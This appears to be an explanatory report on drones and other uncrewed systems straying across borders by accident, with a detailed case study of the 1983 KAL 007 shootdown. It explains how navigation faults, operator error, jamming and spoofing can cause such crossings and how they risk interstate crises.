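# Unintended Border Crossings by Autonomous Systems and the Risk of Interstate Crisis

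## What counts as an unintended crossing by an autonomous system?

At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March 2026, a drone flew out of Russian airspace and struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. It injured no one, and Estonia's chief prosecutor said that on current information Estonia was not its target, according to Valga municipality's *A lost drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant*. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, judges in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) that Ukraine launched the drone, possibly at the Russian port of Ust-Luga, and that Russian electronic warfare (using radio signals to disrupt an opponent's equipment) probably threw it off course.

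One state launched a weapon at another, which probably deflected it, and the weapon hit a third state. That third state belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all.

An incident like this is an unintended crossing, meaning that an uncrewed system enters another state's territory, airspace or territorial sea when the state operating it did not order the entry. Uncrewed systems are aircraft, vessels or vehicles with nobody on board. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, including the one-way kind that flies into its target.

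The definition depends on what the operating state ordered. It excludes the drones that smugglers use to fly contraband from Belarus into Lithuania, because the smugglers mean to cross and no state operates the drones. A harder case is a state that does not order a crossing but can foresee one. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026), citing the Estonian broadcaster ERR, reports that Ukraine will not stop attacking Russia's Baltic ports, which makes further stray drones very hard to avoid. Those crossings are unintended but foreseen, and a government whose territory the drones enter may reasonably care about the difference.

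### Where the border runs in the air and at sea

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, sets the basic rule for the air. Under Article 1, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Article 2 counts the adjacent territorial waters as territory, and this territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22.2 kilometres) from the coast. National airspace therefore covers both the land and the territorial sea. Any state may fly in the international airspace beyond it.

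Crossing the 12-mile limit of a territorial sea has different legal consequences for ships and aircraft. Foreign ships, including warships, may pass through a territorial sea without permission, so long as the passage is continuous and does the coastal state no harm. Lawyers call this innocent passage. *Navigational Regimes* (Pedrozo, 2021), a legal guide for the US Indo-Pacific Command, states that aircraft have no equivalent right, apart from special rules for international straits and for archipelagos such as Indonesia's. A drone that drifts to 11 miles off a foreign coast has therefore entered national airspace without permission, while an uncrewed boat at the same spot may have broken no rule, provided it counts as a ship and is not gathering intelligence.

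For drones the need for permission appears in the Convention twice. Under Article 8, nobody may fly a pilotless aircraft over a member state's territory without that state's special authorization. The Convention otherwise governs civil aircraft only, but Article 3 contains a parallel ban for state aircraft, a class that includes military ones. Neither article has an exception for a machine that wanders in by mistake. (What the state underneath may then do to the machine is a separate legal question.)

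An air defence identification zone, often confused with national airspace, is a much larger area in which a government asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves so that it has time to react. The zone is not sovereign territory, so entering it is not by itself a border crossing. Taiwan's zone dates from 1952, covers more than 150,000 square nautical miles and at first included parts of China's own airspace. In TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*, a former Taiwanese air battle controller describes it as international airspace where anyone may fly and where Taiwan can only issue warnings. Entries are routine. *Surge Before the Summit* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan's defence ministry counted 255 Chinese military flights around the island in September 2026, of which 181 entered the zone.

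On 17 January 2026 a Chinese surveillance drone entered the south-western part of Taiwan's air defence identification zone and flew towards the Taiwan-controlled Pratas Islands in the South China Sea. It entered the islands' territorial airspace at 5:44 a.m. and left at 5:48, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Only those four minutes count as a crossing. Taiwan's defence ministry called the flight highly provocative, rather than treating it as an accident.

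All this assumes that the governments involved agree on where the border is. China claims Taiwan as its own. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific by the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that if American and Chinese forces clashed, Beijing would probably say the incident took place in Chinese air or sea space, whatever the law of the sea provides. Governments can therefore disagree about whether a drone crossed a border at all.

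### Who or what is steering

How a machine strays depends a good deal on who or what steers it. A person steers a remotely piloted machine over a radio or satellite link, usually watching through its cameras. A pre-programmed machine follows a route loaded before launch, essentially a list of coordinates, and its computer corrects the course by comparing its estimated position with that route. A machine with decision-making software also chooses between actions along the way based on what its sensors detect, such as which way to go around an obstacle or which object to attack.

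Whether both of the last two arrangements count as autonomous depends on how the word is defined. In the broad sense, an autonomous system is any machine that, once launched, carries out some or all of its task without further human commands. A drone following a stored route qualifies, although it makes no decisions and would fly into a hillside if its route led there. In the narrow sense, only a machine with decision-making software is autonomous.

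Official definitions of autonomous systems do not settle what counts as an unintended crossing, because governments wrote them for weapons. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). By the end of 2025, government experts meeting under United Nations auspices had provisionally agreed on a similar definition. Their draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, adds that a weapon can still qualify when a human has set the parameters of its target. Both definitions concern the choice of target. A drone that flies itself a long way to an oil terminal chosen by a human is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though nobody steers it during the flight. Navigation is a marginal topic in the UN talks. A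 UN transcript shows that Turkey, for example, reads a central paragraph as not ruling out autonomous navigation within limits a human has authorised.

For border crossings, the important factor is who or what controls the route, which outsiders will struggle to determine. Autonomy depends mostly on software, so CNAS expects autonomous weapons to be essentially indistinguishable from remotely piloted ones.

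It is fairly safe to infer from the way officials talk about the known strays that most were following stored routes. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, listed human or technical errors in setting the drones' routes, along with the effects of Russian air defences, as possible causes of the 39 Ukrainian drone entries that Estonia had counted by December 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The likely targets that have been named were fixed sites such as ports and oil terminals, which do not require a drone that makes choices.

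The evidence about decision-making software is therefore indirect. Some of it carries over, because any machine that steers itself has to know where it is, and a more capable one that loses its position will be just as lost. But the strays provide no evidence on whether software might itself choose a route across a border, for example because the quickest way around an air-defence battery ran through a neighbour's airspace.

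### Four kinds of crossing

Four different causes can put the same dot on a radar screen.

A navigation fault is a failure in the machine itself, without outside interference. Most drones find their position by satellite navigation, such as GPS, or by inertial navigation, which calculates position from the drone's own measured motion and accumulates error over time. If either goes wrong, the drone's actual position differs from the one its computer calculates. A Ukrainian decoy drone that crashed in the Turkish city of Samsun in May 2026 had probably malfunctioned.

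Operator error is a human mistake that the machine carries out. For example, a planner enters a wrong coordinate or draws the route too close to a border, or a remote pilot loses track of the aircraft's position. The state whose border is crossed will find this hard to tell from a fault in the planning software, and Herem's list groups the two together.

Enemy interference includes jamming, which covers a satellite or radio signal with noise so that the receiver loses it, and spoofing, which sends false satellite signals so that the receiver computes a wrong position. Analysts attribute most of the Baltic strays to interference, including the drone that a Romanian fighter shot down over Estonia on 19 May 2026. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time. The interfering crews may only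 have wanted the drone to miss, or they may have wanted it to come down in a NATO country. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considers the first far more likely in most cases, and thinks claims that Russia systematically takes over and redirects Ukrainian drones are probably exaggerated.

A state may also send a system across a border deliberately and pass it off as a fault. Strictly, this is not an unintended crossing, but it belongs in the list because a government that finds a foreign drone in its airspace has to consider the possibility every time. Some analysts have suspected that certain Russian incursions since 2022 were deliberate, but no conclusive evidence has emerged. Ukraine has also been suspected of this. It told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace, and Herem said there was no evidence to the contrary in the surviving parts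 of the drones, as Daily Baltic reported.

The Pentagon lists ways in which autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can fail. FAS, a Washington research group, quoted the 2012 version, which includes human error, malfunctions, communications degradation, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the list repeated in the 2023 revision. It matches the first three kinds described here quite well. It omits pretence, which is understandable in a document about a military's own weapons, but a neighbour's defence ministry has to consider that possibility.

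Real cases do not always fit a single category. If a planner routes a drone along a border and jamming then pushes it across, the crossing is partly operator error and partly interference. Other crossings remain unexplained. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, reported that at least four drones strayed into the airspace of the Baltic states on the night of 10 to 11 November 2026. One that entered Estonia near Krabi had already flown over Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem said there was still no confirmed explanation for it.

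### Crisis and escalation

Most crossings end with a diplomatic protest and a search for wreckage, but this report is concerned with the rare ones that could lead to an interstate crisis. An interstate crisis is a confrontation in which governments see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation, and it can happen without anyone wanting it. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act has an effect that those responsible did not foresee, as when a Russian crew switches on a jammer to protect an oil port and a drone comes down on a power station in a NATO country. It is accidental when nobody ordered the act. In November 2022, for example, a Ukrainian air-defence missile went out of control and killed two people in the Polish village of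 Przewodów. Neither incident led to fighting between NATO and anyone else, and CNAS notes that few major wars have begun with a chance encounter between ships or aircraft. Both labels can apply to the same strike. If the account of the Auvere strike is right, it was accidental for Kyiv and inadvertent for Moscow, which gives each government grounds to blame the other.

A confidence-building measure is a step, binding or not, that states take to make their military conduct more predictable to one another. States may exchange information, admit observers or inspectors, agree on rules of conduct, or refrain from certain operations. The best-known example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and military aircraft should behave near each other.

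### What changes when nobody is on board

The first difference is that no crew can die. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, and the drone crashed in international waters. The United States lost an expensive aircraft, but no airmen were killed or captured. A stray machine can still kill people on the ground, as one did at Przewodów. In May 2026 a Russian drone hit an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galați and injured a woman and her son.

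The other difference is that an autonomous system has nobody on board to answer a radio call. On the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian Su-27 fighter with technical problems lost contact with its base and strayed into Romania. Two Romanian F-16s intercepted it and escorted it to an air base, and a few days later Romania sent it home without its weapons. The incident ended quietly because the Su-27's pilot could see the escort and follow it.

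A drone flying a stored route has no pilot who can answer a radio warning or be questioned afterward. Even when a drone is remotely piloted, the other side has to guess at intent. Taiwan's military broadcast warnings on international radio channels while a Chinese drone was over the Pratas Islands, and the drone left. An operator in China may have heard the warnings, or the flight plan may have turned there anyway. A government in this position has to infer intent from the flight path and any wreckage it can find, then ask the government it suspects of launching the drone, which may not know either.

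## Why did KAL 007 stray over Soviet territory, and why was it shot down?

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 (KAL 007) off Sakhalin Island, north of Japan, after it had crossed Soviet territory. All 269 people on board died. An autopilot had been steering the Boeing 747 away from its route for more than five hours. Unlike a stray drone, the plane had a flight crew of three and working radios, but nobody on board had noticed the deviation.

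The flight of KAL 007 is among the best-documented border crossings by an automated system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, investigated it twice. In 1983 ICAO did not have the flight recorders, which the Soviet Union was hiding. By 1993 it had the recorders and the tapes from the Soviet command centres, and it set out its findings in the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* and the longer report behind it.

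### A switch on the autopilot

The flight left Anchorage, Alaska, for Seoul at 13:00 UTC on 31 August, when it was already 1 September on Sakhalin, twelve hours ahead of UTC. Its inertial navigation system (INS) stored the route as waypoints, which are coordinates for the aircraft to pass over in order. The route ran south-west across the North Pacific and skirted Soviet airspace off the Kamchatka Peninsula.

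In heading mode, the autopilot held the compass direction the pilot had selected, regardless of wind or bends in the route. In INS mode, it followed the line between waypoints and turned at each one. A pilot could change from heading mode to INS mode with one switch, but INS mode took over only when the aircraft was within 7.5 nautical miles (13.9 kilometres) of the programmed track. Farther out, INS mode was only "armed", and the autopilot held the old heading until the aircraft came within range, which never happened if the aircraft was flying away from its track. The panel showed that INS mode was armed, but ICAO points out that it had no indicator showing that heading mode was still in control.

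About two minutes after take-off, controllers cleared the flight to go straight to Bethel, a radio beacon in western Alaska, when able. The aircraft turned to a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees, roughly west-south-west, and ICAO found that it held that heading from the third minute of the flight until the attack. ICAO could not determine whether the crew left the autopilot switch in heading mode or turned it to INS (inertial navigation system) when the aircraft was already too far from its planned track for the system to steer back to it. If they did turn it to INS, they must have done so after passing Cairn Mountain, the first checkpoint, because the aircraft was still close enough to the track there.

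The gap then widened at every checkpoint for which ICAO gave a figure:

| Checkpoint | Distance north of the planned position |
|---|---|
| Cairn Mountain, Alaska | 6 nautical miles (11 km) |
| Bethel, Alaska | 12 nautical miles (22 km) |
| NABIE, over the ocean | 60 nautical miles (111 km) |
| NUKKS, over the ocean | 100 nautical miles (185 km) |
| NEEVA, over the ocean | 160 nautical miles (296 km) |

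The aircraft was 360 miles off course when the missiles hit it near Sakhalin, according to the journalist Murray Sayle's *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993).

### Five hours of missed cues

The crew could have caught the error at Bethel, 49 minutes into the flight, when the plane was 12 miles off course. An INS of that type drifted by less than 2 nautical miles an hour, so drift alone could not explain it. The airline's manual told crews to fly over the last beacon before the ocean and check the INS against it. ICAO found that this crew did neither.

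There were more signs that the flight was off course. The INS displays would have shown the aircraft getting farther from its track, and it did not make the small turns due at each waypoint. ICAO noted that pilots on this route commonly used their weather radar to pick out coastlines, which would have shown the flight straying to the right. It concluded that either the radar was faulty or nobody used it that way. From 14:32 Anchorage could no longer reach the aircraft on the usual short-range radio. Its position reports had to be relayed by KE 015, another Korean Air Lines flight to Seoul, which had left Anchorage 14 minutes after it.

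Some of the readings looked normal, though. The INS registered a waypoint as passed when the aircraft drew level with it, however far off track the aircraft was. It also calculated the time to the next waypoint along the planned track, so the crew's estimates sounded reasonable to controllers. The distance reading increased only slightly with the sideways error, because it measured the straight line from the aircraft to the next waypoint. This line is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are the leg and the sideways error. ICAO calculated that on a 300-mile leg, an aircraft 50 miles off track would show a distance only 4 miles too long (√(300² + 50²) ≈ 304). At 100 miles off track, the excess would be 16 miles.

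The last chance to notice the error came at 18:05, about 20 minutes before the attack. The two Korean crews compared winds, believing they were on the same route and four minutes apart. KAL 007 had a light wind from the south-west, and KE 015 had a much stronger one from the north-east. KE 015's crew asked why they had a tailwind that KAL 007 lacked. After a pause, KAL 007's crew answered "maybe it can be so", and neither crew pursued the matter.

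Other flights suggest that trained pilots could miss all this for five hours. ICAO collected several cases in which crews failed to notice that the autopilot was holding a heading instead of following the INS. Most ended less than 60 nautical miles off track, but in May 1983, three months before KAL 007, one aircraft got 250 miles off. Its crew attributed the error to boredom, complacency and fatigue during an all-night flight over water. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013) quotes Asaf Degani, a NASA scientist who studied the autopilot and counted more than a dozen similar incidents. KAL 007's crew had also crossed many time zones in the preceding days, and ICAO thought that fatigue might have left them content to see each waypoint pass.

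Nobody on the ground caught the error either. Anchorage ended its radar service 27 minutes into the flight. US representatives said that military radar stations in Alaska did not notice the deviation at the time. The civil aviation authority and the air force had no duty to talk to each other about westbound traffic. Japanese military radar picked up an aircraft over Sakhalin, but Japan told ICAO that its operators did not realise it was an airliner off its route.

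### How the Soviet air defences took it for a spy plane

An American RC-135, a four-engined jet that the US Air Force used to eavesdrop on Soviet defences, was circling north-east of Kamchatka that night. KAL 007 passed south of it at about 16:00. The two aircraft were never closer than 75 nautical miles, but Soviet radar plotters confused them and drew only one track. The air defence command had seen RC-135s behave like this before, so it assumed the aircraft heading for Kamchatka was one of them.

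The assumption then contributed to a failed interception. Radar operators lost the aircraft at 16:37. The plotting team predicted from the behaviour of earlier intruders that it would curve south, and controllers sent fighters east to meet it. The airliner had flown straight on. When it reappeared on radar at 16:46, still heading south-west, the fighters had to turn round and chase it. ICAO reports that they gave up at 17:06.

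Soviet officers had reasons to fear letting an intruder escape. In April 1978 another Korean airliner, KAL 902, lost its way over the Arctic on a flight from Paris and entered Soviet airspace near Murmansk. A Soviet fighter hit it with a missile, killing two passengers, and the airliner's pilot landed the damaged Boeing 707 on a frozen lake. The American writer James Oberg argues that after the air defences performed poorly in 1978, their officers must have been determined not to let the next intruder get away so easily. This is a guess about motive, but it fits the account of Gennadiy Osipovich, the pilot who shot down KAL 007. He recalled 1983 as a difficult year for interceptor pilots in the region because American military aircraft kept crossing the border.

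Plotters on Sakhalin marked the approaching aircraft as military. At 17:53 the command declared it a combat target, to be destroyed if it crossed the border. Osipovich, flying a Su-15 fighter, saw it at 18:08 from about 5 kilometres away, but could not make out its type in the dark. Someone on the ground suggested that four contrails would mean an RC-135. A Boeing 747 also has four engines, so counting contrails could not distinguish the two. Osipovich then queried the target with a Soviet electronic identification system and got no response, as he would have with any foreign airliner.

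The aircraft re-entered Soviet airspace at about 18:16 and needed only around ten minutes to cross the southern end of the island. The order of events, as ICAO reconstructed it from the tapes, was this:

- At 18:17 an air defence officer said that the aircraft might be a passenger plane. The command nevertheless confirmed the task of destroying it, with the comment, "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger".
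- At 18:18 Osipovich reported that the target's navigation lights and flashing beacon were on.
- At 18:19 and 18:20 controllers told him to flash his own lights, force the aircraft to land and fire a warning burst.
- Shortly after 18:20 KAL 007 began a routine climb to 35,000 feet, the fighter overshot, and the Soviet command took the climb for evasion.
- At 18:22 the command again ordered him to destroy it.
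- At 18:26:02 at least one of his two missiles hit.

By its own test, the command should have reconsidered what the aircraft was after the report of lights, but it did not. According to ICAO, the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace, so the command centres made no exhaustive effort to identify it, even though some doubt apparently remained. Soviet forces never radioed the airliner, on the emergency frequency or any other. Osipovich later said that he would have lost contact with his controllers if he had retuned his radio. He fired more than 200 warning rounds, but they were armour-piercing rounds, not tracers, which glow in flight. Nothing on the cockpit voice recorder suggests that the crew saw them. ICAO could not establish whether the airliner was still inside Soviet airspace when the missiles hit.

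### Denials and diplomatic damage

The first Soviet account left out the shootdown. In *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, Martynov (1992), a Russian foreign ministry adviser who reviewed the files, quotes the message that Soviet embassies delivered on 1 September. It described an aircraft of unknown nationality that flew without lights, ignored the fighters sent to guide it to an airfield and continued towards the Sea of Japan. Moscow did not admit until 6 September that an interceptor had carried out an order to "halt the flight". Its statement that day called the intrusion a planned American intelligence operation and ended by placing all the blame on the United States.

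The US government also claimed more than its evidence supported. President Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity and told Americans on 5 September that no pilot could have mistaken a 747 for anything but an airliner. American intelligence had already reached a different view. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* quotes a State Department letter, written some years later, saying that US officials "had concluded by the second day" that the Soviets thought they were chasing a reconnaissance aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Benjamin Fischer, who wrote a history of the period for the CIA, compared the act to criminally negligent manslaughter rather than premeditated murder. He also found that the official American position never changed.

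The penalties were mostly civilian. The United States closed the offices of the Soviet airline Aeroflot and barred American airlines from selling its tickets. Thirteen other governments, including Britain, Canada and Japan, announced that they would suspend air service with the Soviet Union for two weeks to two months. The Soviet Union vetoed a critical resolution in the UN Security Council, and its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, stayed away from that autumn's General Assembly. Moscow refused to pay compensation and told its embassies to return any letter asking for it.

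The search for wreckage brought the two militaries into contact again. In October 1983 American officials complained that Soviet aircraft and trawlers were obstructing the search, and Soviet diplomats complained about American aircraft near the Soviet sea border. Martynov records that an American official stressed in reply that Washington very much wanted to preserve the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. Neither side fired on the other. When Gromyko met Secretary of State George Shultz in January 1984, Shultz mentioned the airliner only when discussing how to make the air route safer.

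Moscow had the best evidence, the plane's flight recorders. Soviet crews found them on 20 October 1983, according to The Moscow Times' *Koreans Japanese Want More From KAL Data*, but the Kremlin denied it for years. The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* reports that even Mikhail Gorbachev, at the height of his openness policy, told Western investigators that no such records existed. Boris Yeltsin's government released documents about the flight in October 1992 and gave ICAO the recorder tapes the following January.

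### The spy-flight theory

Soviet leaders seem to have believed their own accusation that the flight was an American spy mission. In a secret memo, the military and the KGB told the Politburo that American services had organised it to collect intelligence and, if Soviet forces shot it down, to use the deaths as propaganda. Versions of the theory also circulated in the West. One early book, reviewed in The New York Review of Books, portrayed Reagan and the dead captain as conspirators. The theory was somewhat plausible because the aircraft had crossed two heavily militarised regions, an American spy plane had been nearby, and an innocent explanation required the crew to have overlooked their instruments for hours.

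ICAO concluded from the flight recorders that KAL 007's autopilot could not have been following the inertial navigation system (INS), which rules out a secret programmed route as well as the official one. The INS steered by true north, while the recorder logged the magnetic heading. The angle between true and magnetic north changed along the flight path, from 24 degrees east near Anchorage to more than 8 degrees west at Sakhalin. If the INS had been in control, the recorded heading would have shifted by many degrees during the flight, with a further change at each waypoint, but it stayed constant. ICAO also concluded that the crew had not been steering by turning the heading control, so nobody was directing the aircraft toward particular places as it crossed Kamchatka and Sakhalin.

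The voice recorder covers roughly the last half hour. The crew chatted and joked with KE 015, and the first officer seemed bored with the flight. ICAO thought this was unlikely if he was deliberately crossing a prohibited area.

KAL 007 passed 12 miles north of Bethel and still reported itself on course, which a critic of Sayle's raised as an objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books before the recorders surfaced. The INS explains this well enough, since it would have signalled Bethel as the aircraft drew level, and a crew who trusted the signal would have reported accordingly. Tampering is a more serious concern because the Soviets held the tapes for nearly ten years, but a Soviet forger would presumably have wanted to support the spy story, which the tapes undermined. ICAO also checked the tapes against air traffic recordings from Anchorage and Tokyo and found no contradictions.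 The recorders cannot rule out that the crew set a heading of 245 degrees on purpose and left it there. That would have been a strange way to run a reconnaissance flight, because the aircraft's path over the targets would have depended on the wind.

### Remedies

On 16 September 1983 the White House (1983) offered civilian aircraft the use of GPS, an American military system, once it became operational, which was expected in 1988. GPS did not reach full operation until 1995, and the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000. According to Time, ending that practice improved accuracy from 300 metres to 20.

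Civilian access to GPS is the most famous legacy of KAL 007, but it did little to address the cause of the accident. The airliner's inertial units were working and had the correct position throughout, but the crew had failed to connect them to the autopilot. A GPS receiver would have given the tired pilots another correct reading that they could overlook. Later airliners show on the panel when the autopilot is in heading mode, which addresses the fault more directly.

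ICAO published a manual on intercepting civil aircraft in 1984, and amended interception rules took effect in November 1986. States also agreed in 1984 to add Article 3 bis, on the use of weapons against civil aircraft, to the Chicago Convention. ICAO issued a second edition of the manual in 1990, after an American warship shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988.

The other remedy was to improve communication between air traffic controllers. On the night of the shootdown, Tokyo's air traffic centre asked its Soviet counterpart in Khabarovsk about the missing flight at 20:30, two hours after the missiles hit, and had to relay the question through Sapporo in northern Japan. According to ICAO, the reply came at 21:50. In January 1984, Shultz asked Gromyko for communications between the air traffic services along the route. This led to the *Agreement among Anchorage Area Control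 Center Tokyo Area Control Center and Khabarovsk* (1986), concluded in Washington on 19 November 1985 and in force from 28 January 1986.

Such a link might have saved KAL 007, but only if someone on the Soviet side had used it. Tokyo had no reason to call, because the crew was reporting positions on the planned route. The Soviet command had about an hour and a half between the failed interception over Kamchatka and the missile launch, long enough to ask whether an airliner was astray. At 17:23 Soviet personnel on Sakhalin checked for long-range aircraft in the area, but only for Soviet ones.

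## How do uncrewed machines end up across a border by mistake?

KAL 007's autopilot was not steering by its inertial units, which had the correct position all night. The autopilots of most drones that strayed into the Baltic states probably did steer by their estimated position, as designed, but the estimate was wrong.

### How a long-range drone finds its way

A drone on a stored route steers from one waypoint to the next, as KAL 007's autopilot would have done in INS mode. Many times a second, its computer compares the drone's estimated position with the line to the next waypoint and moves the control surfaces to close the gap. Unless someone has programmed the border in as a limit (a geofence), nothing on board changes when the drone crosses it.

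Satellite navigation usually supplies the machine's estimate of its position. A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from four or more satellites and calculates its position from the delays, usually to within a few metres. The error does not build up, so the position is as accurate after 800 kilometres as at launch. But the signals are extremely weak, so interference easily disrupts them, according to *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025).

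Inertial navigation is the fallback when satellite signals fail. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and the computer adds these up from the last known position. The system can't be jammed because it needs no outside signal. But every measurement is slightly off, and the errors accumulate. Most long-range drones combine inertial and satellite navigation, using satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate and relying on that estimate during short gaps in the signal.

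A third method compares the ground with a map. A camera photographs the terrain, and software looks for the matching patch on stored aerial or satellite images. A match corrects the accumulated error, much as a satellite position would. American Tomahawk cruise missiles compared radar measurements of terrain height and pictures of the ground with stored maps in the 1980s, and the cameras and computers are now cheap enough for small drones.

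### Errors in the route

If a planner mistypes a coordinate, the drone will navigate correctly to the wrong place. Around the Gulf of Finland, an error of 0.1 degrees moves a waypoint 11 kilometres in latitude or nearly 6 in longitude. The drone's computer cannot catch the mistake because it has only the stored route to check against.

A route can also be careless even if every coordinate is typed correctly. Ust-Luga, the Russian port that may have been the target of the drone that hit Auvere, is only a few tens of kilometres from Estonia. If a planner draws the last leg on the Estonian side of the port, a drone doesn't have to stray far to cross the border.

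### Inertial drift

Some simple geometry gives a feel for the distances. If a drone flies at a constant angle to its intended line, its sideways miss is:

offset = distance × tan(heading error)

A one-degree heading error over 800 kilometres puts a drone about 14 kilometres off course. If the target is 25 kilometres from a third country's border, and that border runs parallel to the drone's path, an error of this size towards the border takes the drone more than halfway there.

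| Heading error | Offset after 150 km | Offset after 800 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 2.6 km | 14 km |
| 1.8° | 4.7 km | 25 km |
| 5° | 13 km | 70 km |
| 9.5° | 25 km | 134 km |

If the drone has no satellite signal for the whole flight, a heading error of about 1.8 degrees is enough to take it over the border. If the signal fails only in the last 150 kilometres, the error has to be about 9.5 degrees. A decent gyroscope would not drift that far in an hour, although a cheap or badly calibrated one might. Drift over the last stretch is therefore a rather weak explanation for a crossing unless something else also went wrong.

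That calculation simplifies real drift, because inertial errors usually grow during a flight. If the heading error climbs steadily from zero to 1.8 degrees, the miss is about half as large as it would be with a constant 1.8-degree error. Flight time matters as much as distance. An airliner's inertial unit like KAL 007's drifted by less than 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) an hour. A propeller drone cruising at 150 kilometres an hour needs more than five hours to cover 800 kilometres, so even with a unit that good it could end up nearly 20 kilometres off course. Single-use drones tend to carry less accurate units.

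Wind can push a drone far off course when it loses satellite navigation. A full inertial system detects the sideways push, but a drone that falls back on holding a compass heading, as KAL 007's autopilot did, drifts with the air. At 150 kilometres an hour, a steady crosswind of just 15 kilometres an hour would carry the drone 80 kilometres sideways over an 800-kilometre flight. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), Finnish investigators found that weather and strong satellite interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland both played a part in the stray drones that came down in Finland in spring 2026. The interference would explain why the wind mattered, because a working satellite receiver would have corrected for it.

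The errors that become known are also a biased sample. A drone is as likely to drift away from the border as towards it, but those that drift away come down in Russia or in the sea, where no neighbouring government counts them.

### Jamming

When a jammer drowns out satellite signals, the drone's computer can detect the loss and switch to fallback navigation. Jamming does not steer the drone, but without satellite corrections, navigation drift and wind can take it off course. Once the drone leaves the jammer's range, its receiver may recover, and the autopilot then heads for the next waypoint from the drone's current position. That new path may cross a border that the planned route avoided.

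According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Russia jams heavily near the Baltic states because its conventional air defences are too limited for the number of drones Ukraine sends. In an early case, a drone left a crater in Estonia's Tartu County in August 2025. Margo Palloson, the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, said it was probably a Ukrainian drone aimed at targets inside Russia and diverted by Russian jamming and other electronic warfare. The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025) reports that he called some of this very preliminary.

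Researchers can locate a jammer with receivers on satellites in low orbit. They calculate its position from small differences in when its signal reaches each satellite and at what frequency. This would show which side was jamming on the night of a crossing, but not that the jamming moved a particular drone.

### Spoofing

A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, so nothing obvious triggers a switch to the fallback. If a drone is flying east and the false signals place it 50 kilometres north of its true position, the autopilot will steer it 50 kilometres south to get back on its line, even though every part of the drone is working correctly. The drift formula does not cover this case, because it can happen without any error in the heading instruments.

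Ship-tracking data give some idea of how large satellite-positioning errors can be. Most large vessels broadcast their satellite-derived position by radio, and in *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) searched these broadcasts for impossible jumps. To reduce false alarms, they counted a jump only if at least two ships from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, appeared to move to almost the same spot, typically within 10 metres. From 9 to 11 January 2026, several ships near St Petersburg appeared to jump about 50 kilometres north or south. Farther west, the reported positions of some eastbound ships looked normal until the ships had passed the Danish island of Bornholm, then jumped to near Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. A drone would have to fly more than 18 degrees off course over its last 150 kilometres to miss by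 50 kilometres through heading error alone.

Winkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method also flagged events around Amsterdam that may be data errors, and that ship broadcasts cannot establish who sent a false signal. Ships' receivers are also easier to fool than a drone that compares its satellite position with its inertial one, because a fairly simple check can reject a sudden jump of 50 kilometres. The ship data therefore show that false positions of this size occur on the approaches to the Russian ports, but it is much less clear how often a drone's computer accepts them.

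After the shootdown over Estonia on 19 May 2026, Ukrainian officials apologised and said that Russia was deliberately disrupting the flight paths of Ukrainian drones, according to Veridica's *Did Ukraine intentionally violate NATO airspace* (2026). Disrupting a drone's flight path is much easier than choosing where it comes down. Defenders can make a drone miss an oil port just by making its position estimate wrong, but to send it to a chosen place in Estonia, they would need to know a good deal about where it was and where it was going.

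### Lost links and battle damage

A remotely piloted drone can also lose its radio link because of jamming, distance or a hill in the way. Its software then follows a preset rule, such as circling, landing, carrying on or flying home. The rule itself can cause a crossing. For example, if the pilot has steered the drone around a bulge in a border, a straight flight home may pass through the bulge. Losing the link matters less for one-way strike drones on stored routes, which often fly without one.

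Air defences may also send a drone off course by damaging it. A shell fragment that bends a fin may leave the drone flying in a long curve, and one that breaks an antenna has the same effect as jamming. Daily Baltic reports that Estonia's defence minister lists both physical and electronic interference by Russian air defences as possible causes of the stray drones.

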